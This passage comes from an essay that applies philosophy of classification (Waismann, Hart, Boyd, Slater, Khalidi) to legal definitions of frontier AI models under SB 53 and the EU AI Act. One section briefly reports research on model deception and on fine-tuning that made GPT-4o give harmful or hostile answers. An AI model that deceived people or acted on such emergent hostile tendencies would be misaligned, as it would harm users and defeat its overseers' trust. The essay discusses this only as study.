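Species may have another kind of strict definition, based on ancestry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organism belongs to a species because it is part of a particular line of descent, so two organisms can be almost identical without belonging to the same species. On this view, being part of the human lineage is both necessary and sufficient for being human, so a child who never learns to speak or reason is as human as anyone else.

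Most philosophers of biology accept some version of this view, but biologists still disagree about what makes a lineage a separate species. *Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* mentions a 1997 survey that found at least 28 species concepts, though the main ones share the idea of a separately evolving lineage. The paper defends the majority view against Michael Devitt, who thinks that species membership can't depend on ancestry alone. Biologists explain an animal's hump by saying that it is an Arabian camel, and Devitt argues that this explains the hump only if being a camel partly consists in having certain internal properties, probably genetic ones. The paper addresses a different part of his case, but one could answer that shared ancestry causes shared genes, so membership in the species is good evidence for a hump without consisting in anything genetic.

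### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who knew Wittgenstein's work well, introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his examples at length. Someone goes into the next room and sees a cat, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and nothing about how people have used the word "cat" settles which. Waismann's argument can be written as follows:

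1. People define a word by distinguishing the things it covers from other things they know about. They might define gold by its spectrum, which distinguishes it from other metals.
2. A new thing can always differ in some respect that nobody considered. A metal might pass every test for gold and also emit a new kind of radiation.
3. In that case, neither the established use of the word nor the facts determine whether it applies.
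4. So no definition of a word for observable things settles every possible case.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it precise by agreeing, for example, that a man is tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. They can't remove open texture this way, because they don't know where the next gap will appear. Shapiro and Roberts borrow a more realistic example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. "Mother" was not vague, but reproductive medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. Speakers had assumed that the first two would be the same person, and when they weren't, the meaning of the word didn't settle which one was the mother.

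Ogleznev (2023), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, thinks that concepts resist complete definition by their nature, not only because the future may bring surprises. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) criticises Waismann for confusing questions about meaning with questions about knowledge, and prefers Wittgenstein's version. In section 80 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a chair that repeatedly vanishes and reappears. People have no rule for whether to call it a chair, and he doubts that they feel the lack of one.

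The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied open texture to law. His chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, from *The Concept of Law* (1961), begins with the observation that lawmakers can't give every person separate instructions. They have to refer to general classes of people, acts and things, so their rules have the open texture of general words. Hart's example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the “open texture” of language*, explains that for Hart such a rule has a core of plain meaning, which includes an ordinary car, surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. A scooter may be one, and COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes how a court could reasonably decide it either way.

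Hart had already used the example in a 1958 debate with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller asked about a military truck in perfect working order that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it wasn't plain to Fuller that the rule should exclude it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that this is an objection to the core and not just to the penumbra, since Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without considering the rule's purpose. One could instead say that the rule does cover the truck and is over-inclusive. The choice affects whether a court may let the truck in or has to wait for somebody to change the rule.

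The best reply to Waismann and Hart is that their conclusion is right but may matter little, because a definition can leave some possible cases unsettled without leaving many actual ones unsettled. A park keeper enforcing a ban on vehicles can turn away cars all year without meeting a doubtful case. Wittgenstein similarly says that a signpost is in order if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances, even though somebody could misread it.

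Unlike ordinary speakers, the law can also deal with gaps by authorising a court or regulator to decide new cases. Shapiro and Roberts list the usual ways of dealing with a gap. People can decide whether the word applies, let it have two meanings, or invent new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Another gap may still appear later, but these methods work well enough when gaps are rare. They work less well when the things a rule covers change quickly, because the court or regulator then has to make many decisions, some of which may come after the harm has occurred.

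Open texture is a reason to prefer a cluster definition only if its list is open, so that a court can consider circumstances nobody wrote down. Such a definition handles unforeseen cases better by leaving more to the court. A rule that covers anything with at least three of five properties still has to name those properties in ordinary words, and any of those words can be unclear when applied to a new case.

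### Nominal and real essence

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (c. 1690), John Locke distinguished two meanings of the essence of gold. The nominal essence is the set of qualities that people associate with the word, such as being yellow, heavy and malleable. The real essence is the arrangement of tiny parts inside the metal that causes those qualities. Locke thought that people had to sort substances by their nominal essences because they didn't know the real ones.

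In the 1970s, the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people use a word like "gold" for whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples they call gold, even before anyone knows what that nature is. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, is yellow and shiny, but it is a compound of iron and sulphur, so it isn't gold. Very fine particles of gold suspended in water look red, but they are still gold. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water and fills the lakes, but has a different chemical composition. He argued that this liquid is not water.

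Their view supports an argument against definitions based on observable marks. The structure causes the other properties that members of the kind share, but the marks and the structure can each occur without the other. A definition that lists only marks can therefore group things that differ in most other ways and separate things that are really alike.

This argument, though often grouped with the others, doesn't count against strict definitions as such. "Having 79 protons" is a strict definition of gold, and a very good one. A cluster definition made from marks can do just as badly as a strict one. Suppose gold were defined as anything with at least three of the properties yellow, shiny, opaque and malleable. Fool's gold would qualify because it is yellow, shiny and opaque, even though it shatters under a hammer.

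One reply is that many useful categories have no hidden structure. Chairs can be made of many materials. Jade is the traditional name for two different minerals that look much alike, and carvers and jewellers have long managed with one word for both. Shapiro and Roberts also point out that the right classification depends on its purpose. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. They quote Putnam himself as accepting that the importance of a property depends on people's interests, though he thought people were normally interested in what a thing is made of.

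The reply is sound for people who only want the marks. Someone who wants yellow, shiny stones for a mosaic can use fool's gold, but an electrical engineer who wants a contact that won't corrode can't, because resistance to corrosion depends on the structure and isn't one of the marks. A definition by marks is therefore risky when people use it to predict something that the marks don't include.

### Whether a stipulated definition can be wrong

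All four arguments concern words whose meaning already depends on usage or nature. A legislature can avoid much of the difficulty by stipulating what a word will mean in a particular law. A stipulation can be inconvenient or badly written, but it can't be false, because it doesn't describe anything. For example, the UK's *Companies Act 2006* counts the first section's landlord with £60 million of assets as a small company, and showing that the landlord is large in the ordinary sense would not refute the Act.

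The same is true of California's SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. If the best model in the world were trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would be a frontier model in ordinary speech but not under SB 53. Legislators drew that boundary for a special purpose, so the mismatch doesn't show that they misunderstood the term. Wittgenstein expressly allowed such boundaries and compared drawing them to defining a pace as 75 centimetres.

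Stipulation is a complete answer to the argument from games, because a law doesn't need to match everything that people call AI. It is also a good answer to the argument from species, because legislators can draw a line on a continuous scale without finding a natural gap, and they can define models by their history. Training compute is a historical property, like ancestry. If two developers produced models with the same abilities but one used compute less efficiently, only that developer's model might count as a frontier model, just as two organisms that look alike can belong to different species.

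Open texture is harder to remove by stipulation, because any definition has to use other words, which may be open-textured too. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of a law that replaces the loose word "home" with the technical term "domicile". This makes the law precise enough for its purpose, but its drafters can never be certain that they have removed every gap.

Model merging is an example from AI. Developers combine the parameters of two finished models to make a third, which takes very little computing. If each original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the merged model passes the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model only if the law adds the two totals together. SB 53's wording about changes to "a preceding foundation model" doesn't clearly settle what happens when there are two. The threshold is precise, but it doesn't determine which operations to count.

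The distinction between nominal and real essence shows the limits of defending a strict definition as a stipulation. Legislators can choose what "frontier model" means without settling what else is true of the models it covers. The duties in SB 53 make sense only if models above its training-compute threshold are more likely than others to be dangerous, which is an empirical claim that could be false.

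Suits makes a similar point about the arbitrary-looking rules of games. Designers can draw the lines wherever they like, but allowing a golf ball that steered itself into the hole would make the game too easy to be worth playing, and rules that are too strict can make winning impossible. A designer who replied that the rules were true by definition would not have answered the complaint that they made the game too easy or too hard.

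### Projectible categories

Philosophers call a category projectible if its observed members are a sound guide to its unobserved members. The idea comes from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which contains a well-known puzzle about an invented word, "grue". With a date added for illustration, an object is grue if either of these is true:

- somebody examines it before 2030, and it is green
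- nobody examines it before 2030, and it is blue

Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. These observations therefore seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the second generalisation implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2030 are blue. Everyone expects them to be green, and the puzzle is to explain what justifies this expectation.

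Goodman stipulated exactly what "grue" means, so he couldn't be mistaken about it, but the word is useless for prediction. A legal category can also be exactly defined and useless for prediction.

Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have long used it, and words that cover the same things, to make predictions. W. V. O. Quine's essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) connected projectibility to similarity. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things don't, and scientists gradually replace people's untaught sense of similarity with better classifications. A new legal term such as "frontier model" does poorly on Goodman's test because it has almost no record of such use. On Quine's approach, its prospects depend on whether a good theory explains why the models it covers are alike.

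Suppose a law covered every model whose developer has its head office at an odd-numbered address. The definition would be strict, precise and easy to check. But if a regulator examined 20 such models and found 10 to be dangerous, it would have no reason to expect the next model from an odd-numbered address to be more dangerous than one from an even-numbered address. Training compute is a much better criterion because there is an explanation for its connection with capability.

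In the first section's invented example of a hundred models, the middle threshold covered 15 models, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. A covered model therefore had a 53 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with about 2 per cent for a model outside the category. These figures describe models already examined, but a law applies to future models, so legislators need a projectible category, meaning one for which this difference persists.

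Suppose another hundred models appear two years later and ten are again dangerous, but better training methods have moved six of the ten below the threshold. If the law still covers 15 models, only 27 per cent of them are dangerous, and the figure for models outside the law has risen to 7 per cent. The definition hasn't changed and every developer has applied it correctly, but it now supports weaker predictions about which models are dangerous.

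A threshold law depends on legislators' predictions that models above the threshold will be risky enough to justify the law's duties and that models below it will be safe enough to leave alone. Better training methods make models on both sides of the threshold more capable, which undermines the second prediction but not necessarily the first.

Whether a category is projectible also depends on what people want to predict. Training compute is a fair guide to a model's general skill but not to its filters. The EU AI Act's category of "AI systems" supports very few predictions about danger, because it includes both spam filters and large language models. A regulator who learned that a language model had helped someone plan an attack would learn nothing about spam filters. But the Act doesn't rely on that category alone, since most of its duties for AI systems depend on how people use them.

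One might object that laws often use categories without making predictions. A rule that everyone must drive on the left exists to coordinate drivers, and a rule that everyone must drive on the right would work equally well. Light duties on AI developers, such as publishing basic information about a model, need only a weak prediction. But somebody still has to explain why the duties apply to these models and not others, and the usual explanation is that these are more likely to be dangerous. A costly duty, such as a yearly audit, needs a more reliable connection between the category and the danger.

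The demand for projectibility doesn't favour either form of definition. The strict definition of gold as "having 79 protons" supports excellent predictions, while a cluster definition that requires any three of five randomly chosen properties supports none. A category supports predictions when something makes its members alike, such as atomic structure for gold or, largely, shared ancestry for camels. In Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters, this source of likeness is any mechanism that tends to keep a group of properties together, even if no single property occurs in every member.

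## Cluster theories of kinds, and whether frontier models fit them

Elk vary, but someone who learns that an animal is an elk can usually predict a good deal about its size, diet and behaviour. Cluster theories of kinds try to explain how a category can support such predictions when its members need not share any one property. The theories differ mainly over what, if anything, has to hold a kind's properties together.

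### Beckner's polythetic classes

In 1959 Morton Beckner, an American philosopher of biology, set out conditions for what he contrasted with a monothetic class, meaning one with a strict definition. Open Measure's *Polythetic Class (Dictionary Entry)* reproduces them. They concern a group of individuals and a set of properties, G:

1. Each individual has a large but unspecified number of the properties in G.
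2. Each property in G occurs in a large number of the individuals.
3. No property in G occurs in every individual.

A class that meets the first two conditions is polythetic. Open Measure's *Fully Polythetic Class (Dictionary Entry)* reserves the term "fully polythetic" for a class that also meets the third. Five invented elk form a class of this kind:

| Elk | Brown coat | Pale rump | Over 180 kg | Lives in a herd | Eats wild grass |
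|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albino cow | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dark-rumped cow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undersized cow | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Solitary bull | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Farmed cow fed on pellets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A strict definition requiring all five properties would exclude every animal in the table, while a rule requiring any four would cover them all.

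Beckner's conditions don't explain why the properties occur together, and some worthless categories meet them. Suppose a computer creates a million imaginary objects and tosses a coin for each of five properties to decide whether an object has it. About 19 per cent will have at least four of the five, and those objects form a fully polythetic class. But an object known to have three of the properties has a one in four chance of having the other two, the same as any other object.

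### Boyd's homeostatic property clusters

Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, added an explanation of why a kind's properties cluster. He thought the properties of many kinds are kept together by something like homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd 1991) defines such a kind by both a cluster of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that make them do so.

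Boyd's later list of mechanisms for species includes breeding within a population, barriers to breeding with others, shared selection pressures and limits on how an embryo can develop. A calf inherits its genes from two elk, so an animal with an elk's coat usually has an elk's stomach and teeth. Interbreeding with other species would break up this combination, but elk seldom do it. The same mechanisms explain exceptions such as albinos. The mutation affects an albino's pigment but not the rest of its development, so one can still predict nearly everything else about the animal.

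The mechanism also affects which animals belong together. In *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History*, Ereshefsky and Matthen (2005) describe a procedure that fits Boyd's view. Biologists plot specimens by observable traits, look for clumps, investigate what produces them, and then redraw the clumps to match what they found. An animal that looked like an elk but came from an unrelated line of descent would move to another group at the last step.

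Philosophers disagree about how widely Boyd meant the theory to apply. Some early followers offered it as a model for all natural kinds, but Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that the popular version differs from Boyd's own.

### Which mechanism counts, and who decides

Carl Craver, an American philosopher of science, argued in 2009 that Boyd's mechanisms alone don't determine where one kind ends and another begins. Biologists who look at one mechanism may merge two groups that they would separate if they looked at another, so someone has to choose which matters more. For example, biologists could treat elk and European red deer as one kind because they can interbreed when people bring them together, or as two because they live mostly apart in the wild and have separate histories. Most zoologists now treat them as two.

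Craver also found a regress. Suppose elk in Montana and elk in Alberta belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism produces both. A theory of kinds then has to explain what makes two mechanisms the same kind, and appealing to a further mechanism only raises the question again. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, considers the reply that each individual mechanism defines its own kind. But then the liver cells in two people would belong to different kinds, which biologists don't accept. The regress might instead end at something with a strict definition, such as a molecule, but Slater doubts that it always will.

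A better reply is to accept that purposes influence the choice of mechanism. A forester who wants to predict damage to young trees may be right to treat elk and red deer alike, while an official who has to keep a native herd free of hybrids must separate them. But whether a category works also depends on facts that neither of them can choose. If the two animals damaged trees in quite different ways, the forester's category would give bad predictions.

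### Slater's stability without a mechanism

Slater thinks Boyd's mechanisms are neither sufficient nor necessary to make a category useful. To show that they aren't sufficient, he describes a guest room with a thermostat. The thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism, but if it tends to short out, a guest can't count on a steady temperature. A robot that restarts the thermostat would help only if the robot were reliable.

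Slater argues that mechanisms are unnecessary, using an example of natural selection that favours extremes. Suppose that very large and very small elk begin to survive better than medium-sized ones, so that selection makes the species less uniform. Over the next ten years, a park ranger could still predict what an elk will eat and where it will spend the winter. Slater concludes that a category can be useful because its properties are stable for long enough, even if no mechanism keeps them together. One could object that inheritance is still such a mechanism. Slater replies that inheritance copies imperfectly, and that it is too easy to call it the stabilising mechanism only when the properties happen to remain stable.

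The stability he requires concerns the connections among properties, and he explains it with a group of friends. If three of the five are at the shopping centre, the other two are probably there as well, though nobody can tell how long they will stay. Slater calls this "cliquish stability". An elk calf's spots fade within months, but while they last they are a good sign that the animal is small and still drinks milk. In symbols, let φ stand for having the cluster, let φ₁, φ₂ and so on stand for having various parts of it, and read "⇒" as "makes probable". For many of the parts:

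φ₁ ⇒ φ, φ₂ ⇒ φ, φ₃ ⇒ φ, …

These connections must also survive changes in circumstances. Slater counts only changes that are relevant to the inquiry and consistent with the laws of nature and the connections themselves. An ecologist needs the elk cluster to persist if wolves return or a winter is harsh, but it doesn't matter whether elk would have been different if their ancestors had lived in a desert. A category can therefore be a kind for one purpose and not for another.

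Other philosophers think Slater gives up too much. *Stable Property Clusters and Their Grounds* (Martinez 2017) argues that a kind's value for prediction depends on something that binds its properties together. A fair roulette wheel can land on red fifty times, but that is no reason to expect red on the next spin. Slater answers that such luck isn't stable, and that people need stability, whatever produces it. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico 2021) argues that a theory that leaves out causes cannot account for some scientific inferences.

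Slater is right that a ranger can predict an elk's behaviour without knowing any genetics. Knowing the causes matters more when conditions change, because a record of properties occurring together doesn't show which changes would separate them. Slater accepts that finding a mechanism may be an important part of showing that a cluster is stable.

### Khalidi's causal networks

Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, keeps causation but drops homeostasis and the single mechanism. He divides a kind's properties into core properties and the derivative properties they cause, often with the help of background conditions. Derivative properties can cause further ones. Khalidi represents this as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A kind corresponds to a point, or a group of points, from which many arrows lead.

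A simplified graph for elk would begin with the genes an animal inherits. These cause it to grow a four-chambered stomach, which lets it live on grass, and in bulls they also cause antlers, which help in fights with rivals. Food is a background condition, since an underfed bull grows smaller antlers. A hunter can infer the genes from the antlers as easily as a geneticist can infer the antlers from the genes, so each can be used to predict the other. But altering the right genes would change the antlers, while sawing off the antlers would not change the genes.

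Khalidi's kinds can have fuzzy boundaries because the core may itself be a loose cluster, and it can fail to produce its usual effects when something interferes. Kinds also vary in how many effects the core has and how reliably it produces them. Gold has a great many effects, while electrons have fewer but their properties go together almost without exception.

Khalidi tests his theory by imagining a capricious billionaire who has a factory make thousands of identical widgets that nobody needs. Each is plastic, 10 centimetres long and exactly 1 kilogram in weight. Anyone who knows that an object is one of these widgets can state its weight, but only because the blueprint specifies it. The widgets' properties don't cause each other or jointly cause anything else, so Khalidi doesn't count the widgets as a natural kind.

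In *The causal structure of natural kinds*, Lemeire agrees that cluster theories can explain why kinds support predictions, but argues that supporting predictions is only part of what makes kinds useful to scientists.

### Members that differ systematically

Ereshefsky and Matthen argue that cluster theories treat variation as a failure of the processes that make members alike, when many species contain stable groups that differ from each other. Bull elk have antlers and testes, while cows have ovaries and carry calves. Unlike albinism, these differences are not accidents that leave an otherwise typical elk without some property. In some ant species, a soldier can be nearly 200 times the size of a worker.

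Boyd replied that the cluster can include conditional properties, such as "if male and adult, grows antlers", which all normal elk have, including the cows. Ereshefsky and Matthen object that the same method could unite bees and apes by giving both the property "antennae if it has bee genes, hair if it has ape genes". Boyd's supporters can require that a single mechanism produce all the variants, but Ereshefsky and Matthen answer that male and female mammals have different chromosomes and develop differently. Their answer seems overstated, because the sexes share nearly all their genes and a cow passes on genes for antlers to her sons.

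Another option is to treat bulls and cows as separate kinds. Ereshefsky and Matthen point out that this would make the antlers harder to explain, since antlers probably evolved through competition for mates and so depend on the relation between the sexes. They propose that biologists explain how traits are distributed in a whole population, with uniformity as one possible result.

*Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* defends the cluster theory by using information theory to redefine what it means for properties to occur together. Elk might illustrate this, since an elk with antlers almost certainly has testes, and an adult without antlers probably has ovaries. The properties are informative about each other although no elk has them all.

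### How many properties are enough

Beckner left the number of properties unspecified, and Slater requires only "a goodly many". Slater thinks the number varies by field. Physicists expect a few properties to go together perfectly, while biologists accept looser clusters of more properties.

A typical mule deer has three of the five properties in the table of elk. It has a brown coat and a pale rump and often lives in a herd, but it weighs much less than 180 kilograms and eats more shrubs than grass. A rule requiring three properties would therefore classify it as an elk, while a rule requiring four would not. Boyd and Khalidi can exclude it without counting properties, because a different breeding population and different genes produced it, but this works only where somebody knows what causes the properties.

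Even then, some cases will be intermediate, such as hybrids. Khalidi quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who wrote that scattered trees on a plain don't prevent people from speaking of two distinct forests on the hills on either side. A legislature that imposes duties on the owners of one forest can't leave those trees unassigned, as a naturalist can, because it has to decide whether each one belongs to that forest.

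### Frontier models as a candidate cluster

The philosophers discussed so far wrote about species, chemical elements and other established categories. The discussion below extends their theories to frontier models, which none of the works described above does.

The table lists properties that might form the cluster, with a reason to expect each to accompany the others and a way it could fail to do so.

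| Candidate property | Why it might accompany the others | How it could come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of skill | Broad training text covers many subjects | A developer concentrates on one market |
| Coding and cyber ability | Finding flaws in software draws on the same understanding as writing it | A developer trains the model specially for one of them |
| Biological knowledge | Textbooks and papers are part of broad training text | A developer filters them out |
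| Long autonomous work | It needs planning, coding and correction of errors | A model answers single questions well but loses track of long tasks |
| Tendencies such as deception | A more skilled model can deceive more successfully | Training changes how a model behaves without much changing its skill |

Requiring any three of the five properties on this list is enough to define a polythetic class. Slater's test also requires that some of the properties make the others probable. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are excellent at biology, and that 15 of the 100 are excellent at both coding and long tasks. If 12 of those 15 are also excellent at biology, having both skills raises the probability of excellence at biology from 20 to 80 per cent. If only 3 of the 15 are, the probability stays at 20 per cent, and the two skills don't help predict the third.

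### How far skills rise together

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using the scores of dozens of publicly available models on standard benchmarks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. The first sum accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and the first three together for about 97 per cent.

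The size of the first component depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If there are *n* tests, each scaled to the same spread, and every pair has the same correlation *r*, then:

share of variation = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

With eight tests, a share of 80 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 between any two. That correlation is strong, but a model can still be much better at one thing than its other scores suggest.

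Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found that abilities were less unified across 29 models and 27 tasks. Three factors described the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension, and basic language modelling. The factors also related differently to a model's size and to whether its developers had trained it to follow instructions. The two studies are compatible, since three abilities can be distinct and still tend to rise together. Both used models far weaker than today's, and ordinary academic tests only indirectly measure the ability to hack or to complete work that takes days.

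Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to newer models and harder tests. A single dimension of general capability again dominated. The second dimension distinguished models that were good at using tools to carry out tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from other models. This profile was typical of Anthropic's Claude models at the time.

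All these results compare models across a wide range of ability. Correlations usually shrink within a narrower group, much as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than among the general public. Suppose two skills are linearly related, with even scatter, and have a correlation of 0.9 across all models. If the models above a legal threshold vary only a quarter as much in one of the skills, the correlation among them is about 0.46. Scores on general tests may therefore separate frontier models from old or small ones very well but be a poor guide to which frontier model is best at hacking.

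### Scale, data and training method

Skills are more likely to stay clustered if they have a common cause. Scale is an obvious candidate because more training compute improves many skills at once. Ruan and colleagues found that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, and that a few underlying dimensions predicted performance on many tasks. In Khalidi's terms, scale would be part of the core, or at least a cause of it, and scores on particular tests would be derivative.

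Training data has its own effect on what a model can do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss in unrelated skills. This experiment is more informative than a correlation because it changed one cause and measured the effect. Biological knowledge usually accompanies general ability because developers usually train on broad text, but a developer can deliberately separate the two. The separation was incomplete here, since the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

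A training method can improve several skills together, as o1's gains in both science and mathematics suggest. But careful reasoning helps with both kinds of question, and the result doesn't show that the same training would improve, say, a model's knowledge of viruses.

Developers' commercial choices may also help explain the cluster. Epoch AI asks whether benchmark scores rise together because skills generalise or because developers work on every benchmark at once. If skills generalise, a developer that trains a model to write software will also make it better at other things, even without trying to. If developers are working on everything at once, the cluster resembles the billionaire's widgets, whose properties go together only because somebody ordered them that way. The experiments above suggest that both causes contribute. The commercial part of the cluster could disappear quickly if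 companies began to specialise.

Craver's question about which mechanism counts therefore matters in practice to legislators. A category based on scale groups models by the size of their training runs, while one based on data would separate a model trained on filtered data from an unfiltered model of the same size. California's SB 53 partly combines the two, because its definition requires broad training data as well as 10^26 operations. Scale is a reasonable basis for a law about general skill, but there is more reason to use data in a law about biological weapons.

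### Where the cluster loosens

The secondary dimension that Epoch AI found means two models with the same overall capability can have different strengths. A narrow biological model is a more extreme case, since it may have one dangerous skill and almost none of the others. Unlike a slightly weaker language model, it isn't a borderline member of the cluster, and lowering the number of required properties wouldn't be a sensible way to include it. Legislators who want to cover such models need a separate category.

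Distilled models have many of a frontier model's skills but a different history. Khalidi discusses "copied kinds", the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term for things that resemble each other because they were made from one another or from a common template. A distilled model fits this description well, since it gets its skills by copying a teacher model, whose own skills come from scale. The distillation clause in New York's original RAISE Act likewise defined models by what they were copied from. The copy may be uneven, though, because a distilled model learns best what its developer asked the teacher to demonstrate.

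Tendencies fit the cluster worst. A model needs some skill to deceive anybody, but a highly skilled model may seldom try. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model did not. The fine-tuning run was tiny compared with the training that produced GPT-4o's skills. Bad tendencies may therefore form their own cluster, in which one makes others more likely, with causes largely separate from those of skill.

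When a company offers one underlying model in a restricted and an unrestricted version, the safeguards make the two differ somewhat as bulls and cows do. Boyd's conditional properties can unite the two versions, since both would help with hacking "if the safeguards were off". The capability definition in Biden's executive order used a property of this kind. Ereshefsky and Matthen's objection also applies here. Almost any model could become dangerous with enough further training, so a conditional property distinguishes between models only if the condition is demanding. The order's "easily modified" was presumably meant to be such a condition.

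### A kind or a quantity

Even a perfect correlation between skills would not show that frontier models are a kind. Height and weight are correlated in people, but people over 1.9 metres tall are not a separate kind of person. Elk and mule deer are separate kinds because few animals fall between them, and because separate breeding populations explain that gap.

Khalidi makes a related distinction between kinds and properties such as mass, which can take any of a range of values. All objects with mass have some effects in common, but an object doesn't gain a rich set of new properties by weighing exactly 1 kilogram. General capability, as the benchmark studies measure it, looks more like mass than like a kind such as elk. Developers release models of many sizes, scores rise gradually, and none of the studies identifies a natural gap between frontier models and the rest. General-purpose language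 models, of which frontier models are the most capable, are more plausibly a kind, because they share a training method that produces many skills at once.

There could still be a gap in the effects. A small improvement in skill might make a model much more dangerous if it let the model do every step of a cyberattack reliably, and so complete the whole attack. For a task of 50 independent steps, raising the success rate at each step from 95 to 99 per cent raises the chance of completing the task from about 8 to 61 per cent. A legislator could reasonably put a boundary at such a jump. But where the jump occurs depends on the task and on how well the targets defend themselves, so different dangers would give different boundaries.

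Because models' skills cluster, a regulator that lacks one test result can estimate it from others, and several imperfect tests together are harder to misread than one. This supports consulting a range of evidence, as the EU AI Act's Annex XIII allows when the Commission designates a model, but it doesn't support treating the cluster as a natural boundary in legal drafting. Deception and safeguards need their own tests because skill scores predict them badly.

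How long the cluster remains useful depends on what it is used for, as one would expect from Slater's account. An official assessing this year's models needs the connections between skills to hold only across this year's companies and methods. A statute may stay in force for a decade, so the connections would also have to hold through new training methods, deliberate filtering of data and specialisation by companies. The evidence from 2023 to 2025 supports the official's use of the cluster much better than its use in a statute.

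## Legal definitions that weigh several properties

Language models' skills tend to rise together, so several kinds of evidence are usually a better guide to a model's abilities than any one kind. The EU AI Act makes some use of this in its category of "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which combines a compute threshold, a comparison with the best existing models and a list of factors for officials to weigh. Psychiatry, employment law and drug law have used similar definitions for decades.

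### High-impact capabilities

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

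The AI Act's standard for high-impact capabilities changes over time, unlike the capability tests in Biden's executive order and SB 1047. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the standard has no fixed level and should rise as models improve. Suppose a model released in 2026 matches the best models of its day. A model released in 2028 with the same abilities and scores might not count as having high-impact capabilities.

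The Act doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced. If only the best one counts, a close second falls outside the definition, whereas if the top ten count, a new model only has to match the tenth. Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but doesn't name any.

A threshold for training compute reduces some of this vagueness. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers allocate computing before a large run begins, the Commission expects them to estimate the total beforehand. Some will therefore have to notify the Commission before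 the model is finished.

### Rebutting the presumption

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to supply the evidence, and can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them for an unfinished model, to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's architecture, training data, training methods and expected use of tools.

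The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A company has a good case if it trained its model with 1.3 × 10^25 operations, using methods that are three years old, and the model scores far below the leading ones. If training took 5 × 10^26 operations, the company would have to explain why the model scored so low despite using so much computing.

Providers can also argue that a model poses no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as the reason. In its view, a model with filters still poses the risks the filters are meant to reduce, and the provider should cite the filters later, when it shows how it is managing those risks. Otherwise, a company could leave the category by promising filters and then have no duty under these rules to keep them working.

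The provider's duties continue after it submits arguments and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

The threshold is fixed but the standard for high-impact capabilities rises, so the threshold will become outdated unless the Commission raises it. As the largest training runs grow, more of the models just above 10^25 will be much less capable than the best models, and their providers will have good grounds for a rebuttal. The Commission could end up correcting for an outdated threshold one model at a time, through a procedure the Act meant for exceptions.

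### Designation under Annex XIII

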